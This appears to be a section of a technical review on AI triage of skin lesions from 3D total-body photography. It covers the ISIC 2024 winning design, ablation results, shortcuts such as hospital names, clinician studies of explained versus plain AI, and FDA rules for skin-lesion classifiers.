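*Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a final test set of 370,704 lesions from 935 patients. The set included 342 cancers (99 melanomas, 190 basal cell carcinomas and 53 squamous cell carcinomas), or one cancer per 1,084 lesions and one melanoma per 3,744. The training data, described in *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), had 401,059 lesions, 393 of them cancers, from 1,042 other patients.

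The pictures came from the Vectra WB360, a booth with 92 cameras that photographs all the exposed skin at once. Software from its manufacturer, Canfield Scientific, finds the lesions and crops a 15 by 15 mm square around each one. The squares average 133 pixels across, so a 6 mm mole is about 53 pixels wide. *Artificial intelligence in three-dimensional total-body photography for skin cancer surveillance* (Lew, Sim and Chan, 2026) notes that dermoscopy is more than ten times as sharp, and that the scans cannot show microscopic structures such as an atypical pigment network.

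The software also measures features of each lesion, including its longest and shortest diameters, area, perimeter, border jaggedness, contrast with the surrounding skin, position on the body, and hue on a scale from red to brown. For colour asymmetry, it calculates how much the colour varies within rings around the lesion's centre. Another feature, "naevus confidence", is the output of a CNN trained on about 57,000 lesions that a dermatologist had labelled.

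Doctors had biopsied only 916 of the 370,704 test lesions. The organisers counted the rest as benign because a dermatologist had examined the patient and not found them worrying. If the dermatologist overlooked a melanoma, flagging it would count as a false alarm. Sensitivity in this competition is therefore the share of cancers found by doctors that a program also flagged.

The organisers scored programs on the part of the AUC where sensitivity is above 80%. This partial AUC runs from 0 to 0.2, and guessing scores 0.02. Dividing it by 0.2 gives the average specificity over sensitivities from 80% to 100%, so the winner's 0.173 corresponds to an average specificity of 86%.

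### The winning design

The winning program has two stages:

1. Three neural networks each estimate from the picture how suspicious the lesion is. Two are vision transformers of a type called EVA, and the third is EdgeNeXt, a compact mixture of CNN and transformer. The developers trained one EVA network on dermoscopic images from other collections, and the other two networks on the competition's own pictures.
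2. Three boosted-tree models receive the networks' estimates, the scanner's measurements, the patient's age and sex, the lesion's site, the name of the hospital, and comparisons with the patient's other lesions. The program combines their outputs into one risk score.

The trees calculate the final score from many inputs, only a few of which are the networks' estimates. Zhou notes in *Machine Learning Approaches for Skin Cancer Detection* that the top teams relied almost exclusively on boosted trees to combine pictures with measurements.

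The winner's exact rank means little because the top five of 2,739 teams scored within 0.001 of each other. Three of those five had ranked more than 700 places lower on the interim test set. Kurtansky and colleagues attribute such jumps partly to the small number of cancers and partly to teams tuning their programs too closely to the interim results.

### What each kind of input added

Kurtansky and colleagues ran an ablation study to find out which inputs mattered, retraining the boosted trees without some of the inputs. They reused the three networks unchanged.

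| Inputs to the boosted trees | AUC, any skin cancer | Lesions examined per cancer found, at 90% sensitivity | AUC, melanoma only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.967 | 98 | 0.962 |
| No pictures | 0.957 | 167 | 0.961 |
| No comparison with the patient's other lesions | 0.956 | 146 | 0.954 |
| No scanner measurements | 0.948 | 165 | 0.949 |
| Scanner measurements alone | 0.939 | 241 | 0.940 |
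| Pictures alone | 0.922 | 309 | 0.929 |

Measurements alone performed significantly better than pictures alone (p = 0.016). Leaving out the measurements also lowered the AUC more than leaving out the pictures did, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

For melanoma, the pictures barely changed the AUC, which was 0.962 with them and 0.961 without. At 80% sensitivity, a doctor would have examined 212 lesions per melanoma with the pictures and 157 without. At 90% sensitivity, the figures were 413 with and 505 without. With only 99 melanomas, either difference may be noise. The version without pictures may still have relied on a neural network, because the scanner's measurements included naevus confidence, which a network may have produced.

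Small differences in AUC have large practical effects when cancer is this rare. Without pictures, the AUC falls by 0.010, but at 90% sensitivity the specificity falls from 92% to 86%. On 370,362 lesions without a cancer diagnosis, that is about 21,000 more false alarms.

In two independent studies of the training data, boosted trees scored higher than image networks alone. *ISIC-2024 SLICE-3D* (Raja, Sultan and Hassan, 2026) used no outside images and reported a cross-validated partial AUC of 0.169 for boosted trees and 0.158 for its best image network. Averaging each lesion's rank from the two gave 0.174. These scores are not comparable with the winner's 0.173, because most programs did worse on the final test set than in earlier tests. Zhou's image network scored 0.149 in cross-validation, and boosted trees that received its output along with the measurements scored up to 0.168. Zhou's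 best program scored 0.152 on the final test set.

This reverses the result of Brutti and colleagues, whose CNN was clearly better than boosted trees on dermoscopic images. The conditions here were more favourable to the trees, which had dozens of measurements instead of seven, at a known scale. The networks had coarse pictures without the fine structures that dermoscopy reveals, and only 393 cancers to learn from.

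More training examples help the networks. In *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection*, Hasan and Rifat (2025) added 30,228 computer-generated images of cancers to the training data, which raised the partial AUC of their EVA network from 0.152 to 0.163. But such gains nearly disappeared once trees combined the networks with the other inputs. According to Raja and colleagues, the winning team's own generated images of cancers added only 0.0007 to the score.

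### Comparing a mole with its neighbours

Many of the trees' inputs are based on the "ugly duckling" rule, by which a doctor suspects a mole that looks unlike the patient's others. These inputs measure how far each lesion's diameter, hue or contrast is from the average for all the patient's lesions. For example, a 5 mm mole is unremarkable on someone whose moles average 5 mm but twice the usual size on someone whose moles average 2.5 mm. A tree given only the diameter cannot distinguish between these two cases.

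In the ablation study, these comparisons raised the AUC from 0.956 to 0.967 (p < 0.001). The gain was similar, from 0.937 to 0.948, when the trees had the pictures, the patient's age and sex, the lesion's site and the hospital name but no scanner measurements. When the comparisons were added to the pictures alone, the AUC hardly changed (0.922 to 0.923).

Raja and colleagues attributed about 65% of the reduction in their trees' prediction errors to features that compare a lesion with others on the same patient. That figure probably overstates how much the trees depended on the comparisons, because the difference between a lesion's hue and the patient's average also carries information about the hue itself, and the trees can use either input. The AUC of the winning program, a different model, stayed at 0.956 when the comparisons were missing.

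A comparison such as "at least twice as wide as the patient's average mole" can be as easy for a doctor to understand as an ordinary measurement. It is harder to check, because that requires measuring every mole on the body. For the same reason, the winning program cannot assess a lesion from a single photograph of that lesion alone.

### How many lesions a doctor would still examine

At 90% sensitivity, the winning program would flag 308 of the 342 cancers and miss 34. A doctor would examine 98 lesions for each cancer found, or about 30,000 in total. That is 32 lesions per patient, compared with an average of almost 400 per patient on the scans.

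| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 308 | 34 | 342 |
| No cancer diagnosis | about 29,900 | about 340,500 | 370,362 |

A specificity of 92% at this sensitivity would be excellent on most of the collections in the previous section, where cancers were far more common. At 80% sensitivity, the doctor would examine about 51 lesions per cancer, or 15 per patient, and the program would miss 68 cancers.

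A flag here means that a lesion should be examined more closely, probably with a dermatoscope, rather than biopsied straight away. Some false alarms would be useful, because the organisers counted actinic keratoses as benign even though they can develop into cancer. The time saved is harder to estimate. Examining 92% fewer lesions would not shorten the appointment by 92%, because dermatologists can dismiss many moles at a glance.

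A clinic could instead examine the 15 highest-scoring lesions on every patient. This would require about 14,000 examinations, nearly as many as the 80% threshold, but on average the winning program would find only 73% of the cancers in each patient who had any. A common threshold directs examinations to the riskiest lesions across all patients, while a fixed quota uses some of them on patients with nothing suspicious.

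Three quarters of the test patients had no diagnosed cancer, but most of them probably had at least one lesion flagged, since the average was 32 flags per patient. Lew and colleagues cite clinical tests in which AI wrongly flagged lesions on 93% of healthy patients. They conclude that researchers still need to test these programs prospectively, on new patients in ordinary clinics, before clinics use them routinely.

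### A readable formula against the winner

Before the competition, Marchetti and colleagues had built a much simpler program for the same scanner. It is a regression that computes a weighted sum, like the ABCD score. Its inputs are 11 of the scanner's measurements, including area, border jaggedness, colour variation and contrast, along with the lesion's location on the body. Anyone with the weights and the measurements can check the sum.

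Kurtansky and colleagues ran this formula on the competition's test set:

| Melanoma only | Regression of Marchetti and colleagues | Winning program |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.893 | 0.962 |
| Lesions examined per melanoma found, at 80% sensitivity | 739 | 212 |
| Lesions examined per melanoma found, at 90% sensitivity | 1,610 | 413 |
| Melanomas that were the patient's highest-scoring lesion | 18% | 28% |
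| Melanomas below the patient's top 5% of lesions | 32% | 21% |

At 90% sensitivity, a doctor relying on the regression would examine about 150 lesions per patient, compared with about 39 with the winning program. Neither program reliably ranks the melanoma first. The winning program ranked a median of five harmless lesions above the melanoma on the same patient.

The comparison does not show how much accuracy must be lost to keep a formula readable. According to *3D Total Body Photography as a Promising Innovation*, Marchetti and colleagues worked with scans of only 35 patients, whereas the competitors had more than 1,000 and could add outside images. The regression also does not compare a lesion with the patient's other lesions. Boosted trees using only the scanner's measurements had an AUC of 0.940 for melanoma, which closes about two thirds of the gap without images, patient data or comparisons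 between lesions. Some of that improvement is due to the larger training set and some to the trees' ability to use combinations of measurements. Refitting the regression to the competition's training data would separate the two effects, but Kurtansky and colleagues used its original weights.

### What a doctor could check

The winning program's inputs have names, unlike the internal features of a CNN, but there are far too many for a person to follow. Hasan and Rifat, whose program has the same general design, gave their trees 214 inputs, including 76 measurements adjusted for the patient and five neural network outputs. Their final score combines 45 boosted models, each made of many trees.

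A few inputs cannot replace the full set. In the trees of Raja and colleagues, the lesion's hue was the most important input but accounted for only 3.3% of the total reduction in error. The next three inputs together accounted for another 7.1%.

The scanner's measurements are another obstacle. The dataset paper by Kurtansky and colleagues defines each one in words, but the software that computes them is proprietary, and ISIC refers users to Canfield's patent. A doctor can check a diameter with a ruler but has to trust the software when it rates colour irregularity as 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. A clinic with another scanner cannot run the program unless it can reproduce the same measurements.

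Kurtansky and colleagues averaged the lesion rankings of the 500 best entries and correlated the averages with the measurements to get a general idea of what the programs responded to. Redder lesions tended to rank higher (the correlation with hue, which is low for red and high for brown, was −0.55), as did larger lesions (0.35 to 0.37) and those with more varied colour (0.34).

Border irregularity and asymmetry correlated only weakly with the rankings, although both are standard warning signs of melanoma. The paper reports inconsistent correlations in different places, 0.18 and 0.01 for border irregularity and 0.07 and −0.07 for asymmetry. One likely reason for the weak correlations is that 71% of the cancers were not melanomas, and the outlines of basal and squamous cell carcinomas need not be irregular in the same way.

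A single short tree would be much easier to check, but Kurtansky and colleagues did not test one, and apparently nobody has published a test of one on these data since. A short tree would be awkward for this task because it gives every lesion in an end node the same risk. With eight end nodes, it would sort a patient's 400 lesions into only eight levels, so a doctor who wanted the 15 most suspicious would often have to choose among tied lesions. It would also flag nothing unless a missed cancer counted as much worse than a false alarm. For example, it would flag an end node where one lesion in 200 is a cancer only if a missed cancer counted as worse than 199 false alarms.

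A short tree might still do fairly well. Hue alone gave an AUC of 0.81 in the study by Raja and colleagues, and a tree could add size and a few comparisons with the patient's other moles. Comparing the tree's accuracy with the winner's 0.967 would show how much using hundreds of inputs helps.

### Hospital names and other shortcuts

The competitors' models could use the name of the hospital as an input. In the training data, 81 of the 51,768 lesions from Brisbane were cancers, compared with 13 of the 65,218 from Basel. Based on the hospital alone, a lesion from Brisbane was therefore almost eight times as likely to be a cancer as one from Basel.

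Some of that difference may be real, since Queensland has strong sun. But it also reflects how each hospital selected its patients, and the hospitals gave priority to people who had already had a biopsy or a skin cancer. A program that learns the difference would score the same mole differently depending on where the patient was scanned. The hospital's name would not help the program at a hospital outside the training data. Kurtansky and colleagues advise reassessing the models on local patients before using them in a new place.

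It is unclear how much the hospital name contributed, because the ablation study grouped it with age, sex and body site. Adding all four raised the AUC from 0.949 to 0.957 when the trees had measurements and comparisons but no pictures. About 22% of the test patients came from two hospitals that had supplied no training data, but the paper does not give a separate AUC for them.

Even if developers delete the hospital column, a model may still be able to infer the hospital from other columns. Of the 115,156 training lesions photographed in ordinary white light, 114,545 came from New York, while most other hospitals used polarised light. Lighting has its own column, and it affects both the colour measurements and the number of lesions recorded per patient, because pigmented lesions are easier to detect in polarised light. A doctor who saw "total lesion count" in a tree would assume it described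 the patient's skin, when it may also reflect the lighting.

The way the organisers collected the lesions may have created another shortcut. The software exported lesions of any size if a doctor had marked them, but otherwise only those larger than 2.5 mm. Lesions smaller than 2.5 mm are therefore in the data only because a doctor took an interest in them, and trees could learn to treat very small lesions as suspicious for that reason alone. Researchers could check for this by removing these lesions from the test set.

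### Why boosted trees do well on tables

The scanner's measurements form a table, with a row for each lesion and a column for each measurement. Boosted trees suit such data for several reasons:

- A question such as "is the area above 20 mm²?" depends only on the order of the values. Converting the area to another unit or taking its logarithm leaves the tree's choices essentially unchanged, and one absurd value does little harm. A neural network multiplies the values by weights, so developers usually have to rescale them first.
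- A tree never has to use a column that does not help. A network starts with some weight on every column and has to learn from the data which ones to ignore, which is hard with 393 cancers.
- Risk can change abruptly at a threshold or only for a combination, such as a red lesion on the head. A tree needs one or two questions for this, whereas a network has to build a sharp step out of smooth functions.
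- CNNs are efficient on photographs because neighbouring pixels belong together, so one filter is useful all over the image. The columns of a table have no such arrangement. Age could stand next to hue or ten columns away.

In Zhou's experiments, neural networks that combined the picture with the measurements had a partial AUC of 0.148 or 0.150, depending on the method, about the same as the 0.149 for the picture alone. Boosted trees that received the measurements and the image network's output reached 0.164 to 0.168. Zhou describes an automatic search for the best settings for the trees but not for the networks, so the comparison may favor the trees.

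### Whether neural networks have caught up

For years, boosted trees were the standard choice for tabular data. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux titled "Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?" By 2026, tree-based models no longer generally outperformed deep learning on such data.

The change came from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A researcher gives the network labelled training rows along with the new cases, and it predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. According to *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), these models now frequently beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized tables. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the foundation model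 TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, on 13 of 14 tables about loan defaults.

Results on medical tables are more mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on a diabetes table (0.842 against 0.828) and a heart disease table (0.901 against 0.885). On two tables of hospital records, MIMIC and eICU, XGBoost scored about 0.03 higher.

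Foundation models are poorly suited to tables like the ISIC 2024 training table, which has 401,059 rows grouped by patient. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 methods on 142 tables and found that foundation models were competitive up to about 100,000 training rows. They fell behind on larger tables and on grouped ones, where the test cases come from people or places absent from the training data.

Trees are not necessarily the best choice for such a table either. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) introduced a successor that ranked first overall on the same benchmark. Carefully tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks gave the best results on the grouped and the very large tables, though TabPFN-3.5 matched the strongest methods on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows.

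Replacing the boosted trees in a program like the ISIC 2024 winner with a neural network would not make the program much harder for a doctor to interpret. Nobody can follow 45 boosted models or the 220 million weights of TabPFN-3.5, but in both cases the doctor could still inspect the measurements that go in.

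## What clinicians do with a classifier's reasons

The accuracy figures in the two previous sections are for classifiers working alone. In a clinic, a doctor would normally see the classifier's verdict and then decide whether to remove the lesion. A doctor who also saw the reasons might notice when a verdict is wrong. But doctors might also want reasons, and trust a classifier more when they get them, without diagnosing any better. Finding out whether reasons improve diagnoses takes an experiment, because surveys can show what doctors want but not how well they diagnose.

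### What doctors and patients ask for

Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees. Of these, 56.5% were strongly concerned about not understanding how an AI system reached its result, and 59.3% about inaccurate diagnoses. Asked what they would need to know before trusting such a system, 91% called its accuracy essential or highly important, and 82% said the same of the data and patients behind it. About half said a system that supports their diagnoses should make no more errors than the best dermatologist. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey. Of the respondents, 57% had never used AI for clinical work, so the answers mostly describe expectations.

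In a survey like this, people can ask for both accuracy and reasons. A conjoint survey makes them choose between hypothetical systems that differ in several features at once, and researchers calculate from the choices how much each feature counted. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites one about skin cancer diagnosis, with 178 patients and 115 dermatologists:

| | Patients | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
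| Weight given to explainability | 27% | 20% |
| Weight given to accuracy | 21% | 33% |
| Found a system unacceptable if neither doctor nor patient could follow its assessment | 42% | 48% |

Patients cared more about explanations than accuracy, while dermatologists cared more about accuracy. How much each factor mattered depends on the options the survey offered. It described accuracy only as worse than, equal to or better than the average dermatologist's, so respondents didn't have to say how many missed melanomas they would accept in return for an explanation. Many respondents had had melanoma themselves.

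A UK study cited in the same review asked citizens' juries to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one. For healthcare, 86% to 92% of jurors chose accuracy. For areas such as criminal justice, most preferred explanations. People therefore seem to strongly want explanations when accuracy doesn't suffer, but much less so when they think explanations would lead to more wrong diagnoses.

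### Whether reasons improve diagnoses

AI support usually helps clinicians even when it gives no reasons. Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, found nine studies that tested dermatologists with and without such support, and accuracy rose in all nine. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies and 67,700 evaluations, reports the smallest gains for dermatologists and the largest for other clinicians, such as family doctors. To show that reasons help, researchers therefore have to compare AI that gives reasons with AI that doesn't, not with unaided doctors. Of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, Allen and colleagues counted only eight that studied how people use the reasons.

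Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, made the comparison with a concept model. Their neural network looked for dermatologist-approved signs, such as thick branched lines or black dots at the lesion's edge. The program classified a lesion as melanoma if the network found at least two signs of melanoma. The explanation named the signs and outlined the part of the photograph on which it based each one. The researchers used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted complained that coloured heat maps hid the lesion.

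The 116 participants were 115 dermatologists, about a third of them still in training, and one specialist nurse. Each judged 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, and one repeated image. They did this first unaided, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and reasons, with at least two weeks between rounds.

| | Unaided | Plain AI | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
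| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

AI support without reasons raised clinicians' accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding reasons raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Of the 116 clinicians, 52 did better with reasons than without them, 34 did worse and 30 did equally well.

Trust and confidence rose much more clearly when the AI gave reasons. Clinicians trusted its decisions 17.5% more and were 12.3% more confident in their own diagnoses. The program labelled the evidence for each sign as strong or weaker, but clinicians' average trust score was almost the same for strong evidence (6.95 out of 10) as for weaker evidence (6.96). Trust varied far more with whether clinicians agreed with the diagnosis, with scores of 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they did not.

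A rough calculation shows why higher trust did not bring higher accuracy. The network's own balanced accuracy was 81%, so in 100 lesions it would be right about 81 and wrong about 19. The agreement rates then imply these results:

| Out of 100 lesions | Plain AI | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts a correct verdict (81 possible) | 65 | 67 |
| Clinician rejects a wrong verdict (19 possible) | 7 | 6 |
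| Correct diagnoses | 72 | 73 |

When shown the AI's reasons, clinicians accepted slightly more of its diagnoses, both right and wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The increase for wrong diagnoses alone was not statistically significant. Clinicians would have scored about 81% by copying the AI every time, so they did not learn from the reasons when to overrule it.

In a later study, explanations did improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with AI that gave no explanations and then with AI that did. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Over 16 images, that gain amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20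 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device instead of a webcam, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant.

The researchers suggest several causes for the different results. The newer classifier was more accurate on its own test images (86.5% against 81%), it showed only its most confident reason instead of all of them, and the dermatologists did not also have to rate their trust and confidence. The reasons may also have had little to do with the gain. In both studies, everyone diagnosed the same lesions first with the plain AI and then with the explained AI, and a second look at a photograph may improve a diagnosis even without new information. Giving another group the plain AI twice would show how much a second look helps.

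The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. With plain AI, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed with the diagnosis and 19.6 when they disagreed. With reasons, they averaged 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists therefore looked harder at images when they disagreed with the AI, and the reasons gave them more to look at. For lesions that the AI got wrong, however, the researchers found no significant difference between the two phases.

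The two classifiers also produced their reasons differently. The 2024 system based its diagnosis on the number of signs. The 2025 network had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs so that it could be trained on images without labelled signs. The 2025 study, which found the significant gain, therefore tested reasons that came with a diagnosis but did not determine it. Dermatologists may find such reasons useful as reminders of what to look for, but they cannot use them to check how the network reached its diagnosis.

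It is unclear which clinicians benefit most from a classifier's reasons. In a 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the reasons (a correlation of 0.2), and those who rarely used dermoscopy did worse with reasons than with AI that gave none. In a 2025 study, years of experience made no difference.

### Readable measurements instead of a network

Both studies explained a neural network. There is much less evidence on measured features, the kind a decision tree uses. Gareau and colleagues showed their biomarker app to ten clinicians aged 26 to 64, who rated its usefulness in their own clinics at 2.3 out of 4 on average. Younger clinicians rated it higher (a fitted line gives about 3.1 at age 30 and 2.0 at age 60), but ten people are too few to be sure of the trend.

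The clinicians liked the risk score least of all the app's features, which supports showing them more than a number. But they could take in only a few biomarkers at a time. Unlike a forest, a short decision tree would suit this limit, because a single path uses only a few measurements.

Gareau and colleagues asked these clinicians for their opinions but did not measure whether the app made their diagnoses more accurate. To test whether seeing a tree's reasons improves accuracy, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same tree's verdicts and show only one group the path behind each verdict. If some of the tree's measurements were wrong, researchers could also see how often doctors notice the errors.

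### When the classifier is wrong

A convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis may do more harm than no explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 623 people without medical training in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Each person judged whether 12 lesions were melanomas or naevi, with and without AI. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant. One group saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence. The others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a model that processes images and text.

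| Participants saw the diagnosis and | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| A heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped clinicians more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations did better overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. If these effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, written explanations would be worse than the diagnosis alone once the AI was right on fewer than about 58% of lesions.

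In one case, the AI misclassified an atypical naevus as a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the lesion's two halves. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but atypical naevi often have it too, so the explanation described a real feature while supporting the wrong diagnosis. Participants trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

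The AI also did little to help people recognise melanomas. Overall accuracy rose by six percentage points, mostly because fewer naevi were mistaken for melanomas. Accuracy on naevi rose by 11 points, and since half the images showed melanomas, accuracy on those rose by only about one point.

Doctors may be harder to mislead. In the same paper, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely skin disease from a photograph, helped by AI that was right about 79% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 11.5% to about 33%, and they improved most when the AI gave a diagnosis without an explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians benefited from written explanations whether or not the AI was right. However, the task was not melanoma diagnosis, and physicians who were right 11.5% of the time without help had little accuracy to lose. In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues,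 dermatologists distinguishing melanomas from naevi agreed with about two thirds of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

Lay people and physicians did worse on lesions that the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A clinic can reduce this risk with any classifier, readable or not, by having the doctor record a diagnosis before the software shows its own.

### The dispute over interpretable models

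Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and co-author of the optimal-tree algorithm described earlier, argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of using post-hoc explanations of black boxes. As Chanda and colleagues summarise her objection, a heat map leaves the user to work out why a region matters. A dermatologist who finds an atypical pigment network in the highlighted area will assume that the classifier relied on it. If the area also contains surgical ink, the classifier may have relied on that, and the dermatologist cannot tell.

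This criticism is sound for melanoma classifiers, which often respond to ink and other shortcuts. A clinician can at least see which measurements a decision tree used.

Rudin's remedy is harder to apply, because it needs an interpretable model about as accurate as the black box. In the comparison by Brutti and colleagues, even boosted trees flagged far fewer melanomas than the CNN. Chanda and colleagues say they refute the idea of a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, since their explainable network scored 81% and an ordinary one 80%. But each figure has a margin of error of about five points, and the part of their system that detects the signs is a black box. Their result shows that a network can name signs without losing much accuracy, but not that a fully readable classifier can match a CNN.

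Readable reasons may also cause the same bias as heat maps. A doctor who reads "irregular streaks" may look for streaks and see them. Dermatologists disagree about such signs often enough to make this a real risk. In the 2024 study, showing dermatologists the signs did not make them better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that thorough testing, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, can show that a classifier is reliable without the problems that explanations bring. The philosopher Alex John London also holds that tested performance can matter more than an explanation. Medicine has precedents for this, such as aspirin, which doctors used for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

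The best support for this position comes from a clinical study described by Allen and colleagues. Dermatologists examined patients, recorded how they would treat each lesion, and then saw a commercial neural network's output. When they took the output into account, both sensitivity and specificity improved, and unnecessary removals of benign naevi fell by 19.2%.

Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, tested another opaque classifier, an ensemble of 90 CNNs that had won the 2020 ISIC competition. Doctors at eight German university hospitals photographed suspicious lesions before removing them. The researchers set the classifier's threshold using one hospital's lesions and tested it on 1,571 from the other seven. The network flagged 602 of the 653 melanomas, while the dermatologists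 had identified 479. The network also wrongly flagged 300 of the 918 other lesions, while the dermatologists had misdiagnosed 158 as melanoma.

The case for the black box is weaker than it looks, because the dermatologists had all these lesions removed, including the 174 melanomas that they had diagnosed as something else. If a clinic had removed only the lesions that the network flagged, it would have avoided up to 618 operations and left 51 melanomas in place. The study included only lesions that the dermatologists found suspicious, so it cannot show how many melanomas they failed to suspect.

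A test can reveal a classifier's failures only on the kinds of cases it includes. The researchers told the doctors to avoid skin markings in the photographs. This was sensible for image quality, but it meant the test could not show whether the network relied on such markings, the best-documented shortcut. Only five of the 1,571 lesions came from patients with the two darkest skin types, and one of those was a melanoma. The test set did include a difficult group, lesions on palms and soles. Of the 18 that were not melanomas, the network wrongly flagged 11 and the dermatologists four.

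Examining a classifier's reasons can fill some of these gaps even if no clinician sees them. The audit by DeGrave and colleagues found that darker skin around a lesion could raise the melanoma score, which gives developers a specific weakness to test for. With a decision tree, an auditor can start by reading the questions, which is an argument for using interpretable models.

Reasons during an appointment would be most useful when the doctor and the classifier disagree. Heinlein and colleagues report how many lesions the network, the dermatologists or either of them got right, which is enough to work out how often they disagreed:

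| Who diagnosed melanoma | Melanomas | Other lesions | Share that were melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 458 | 85 | 84% |
| Only the network | 144 | 215 | 40% |
| Only the dermatologist | 21 | 73 | 22% |
| Neither | 30 | 545 | 5% |

Heinlein and colleagues point out that the network, the dermatologist or both were right about 95% of the melanomas and 91% of the other lesions. No simple rule achieves both figures. If a clinic treats a lesion as melanoma whenever either one calls it melanoma, sensitivity is 95% but specificity falls to 59%. To do better, the dermatologist would have to pick out the 144 melanomas among the 359 lesions that only the network flagged. Good reasons from the network might make that possible. The reasons in the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues probably would not have been enough, because they made clinicians slightly more likely to accept the AI's verdict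 whether it was right or wrong.

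## What regulators require of a skin-lesion classifier

The rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not require a melanoma classifier to be interpretable, so they give little support to the common argument that regulators prefer decision trees to black boxes. They require manufacturers to show that a device works and to tell users how well it works, for whom, and what its output means. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised two skin-cancer devices, MelaFind and DermaSensor, that give doctors a verdict without reasons.

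### How the FDA classifies the software

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. A new type of device starts in class III, the strictest, where the manufacturer needs premarket approval. Class II devices have to meet requirements called special controls. Their manufacturers usually file a shorter application, a 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

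Two class II categories cover software for suspicious skin lesions. One is for physicians trained to diagnose skin cancer, such as dermatologists, and contains MelaFind and Nevisense, which measures the skin's electrical impedance. The FDA moved both from class III to class II in a final order effective 24 April 2026, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (Federal Register, 2026). The other category is for physicians without that training, such as family doctors, and its first device was DermaSensor. The definition in the FDA's *Product Classification* covers software that analyses "optical or other physical properties" of a lesion and returns a classification. In both categories, a doctor must already have found the lesion suspicious, and the device's output may not serve as a diagnosis on its own.

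Neither definition depends on how readable the algorithm is. A tree and a CNN that classify the same photographs would face the same special controls. For the dermatologists' category, the main ones are:

- Doctors who use the device must assess lesions more accurately than doctors who do not.
- The device alone must flag at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, or the manufacturer must give a clinical reason for a lower figure. The manufacturer must also justify the specificity.
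- Dermatologists or similar users must select the test lesions, and the tests must cover different ages, body sites and skin types, with separate results for relevant groups.
- The device must give consistent results across operators and in difficult conditions.
- Tests must show that the intended users can operate it safely.
- Surveillance after the device goes on sale must confirm its performance, unless the FDA decides that the earlier data are enough.
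- The labelling must give the sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm, and name groups for whom the device may work less well.

The labelling must also include the information users need to interpret the output. This is the closest the controls come to requiring an explanation, but a manufacturer can comply by stating what a score means without saying how the software calculated it.

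In July 2022 the FDA asked an advisory panel about the move to class II. Most members thought there was too little information to write adequate controls, and some wanted transparency about how developers had built the algorithms. The FDA went ahead with the move and responded to the request for transparency by requiring labels to describe the patients used in development or training. It therefore treated transparency as disclosure about data and performance. The FDA took a similar approach in the nonbinding principles on transparency that it published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024. Under the principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The qualifier "when available" allows for devices whose logic can't be explained.

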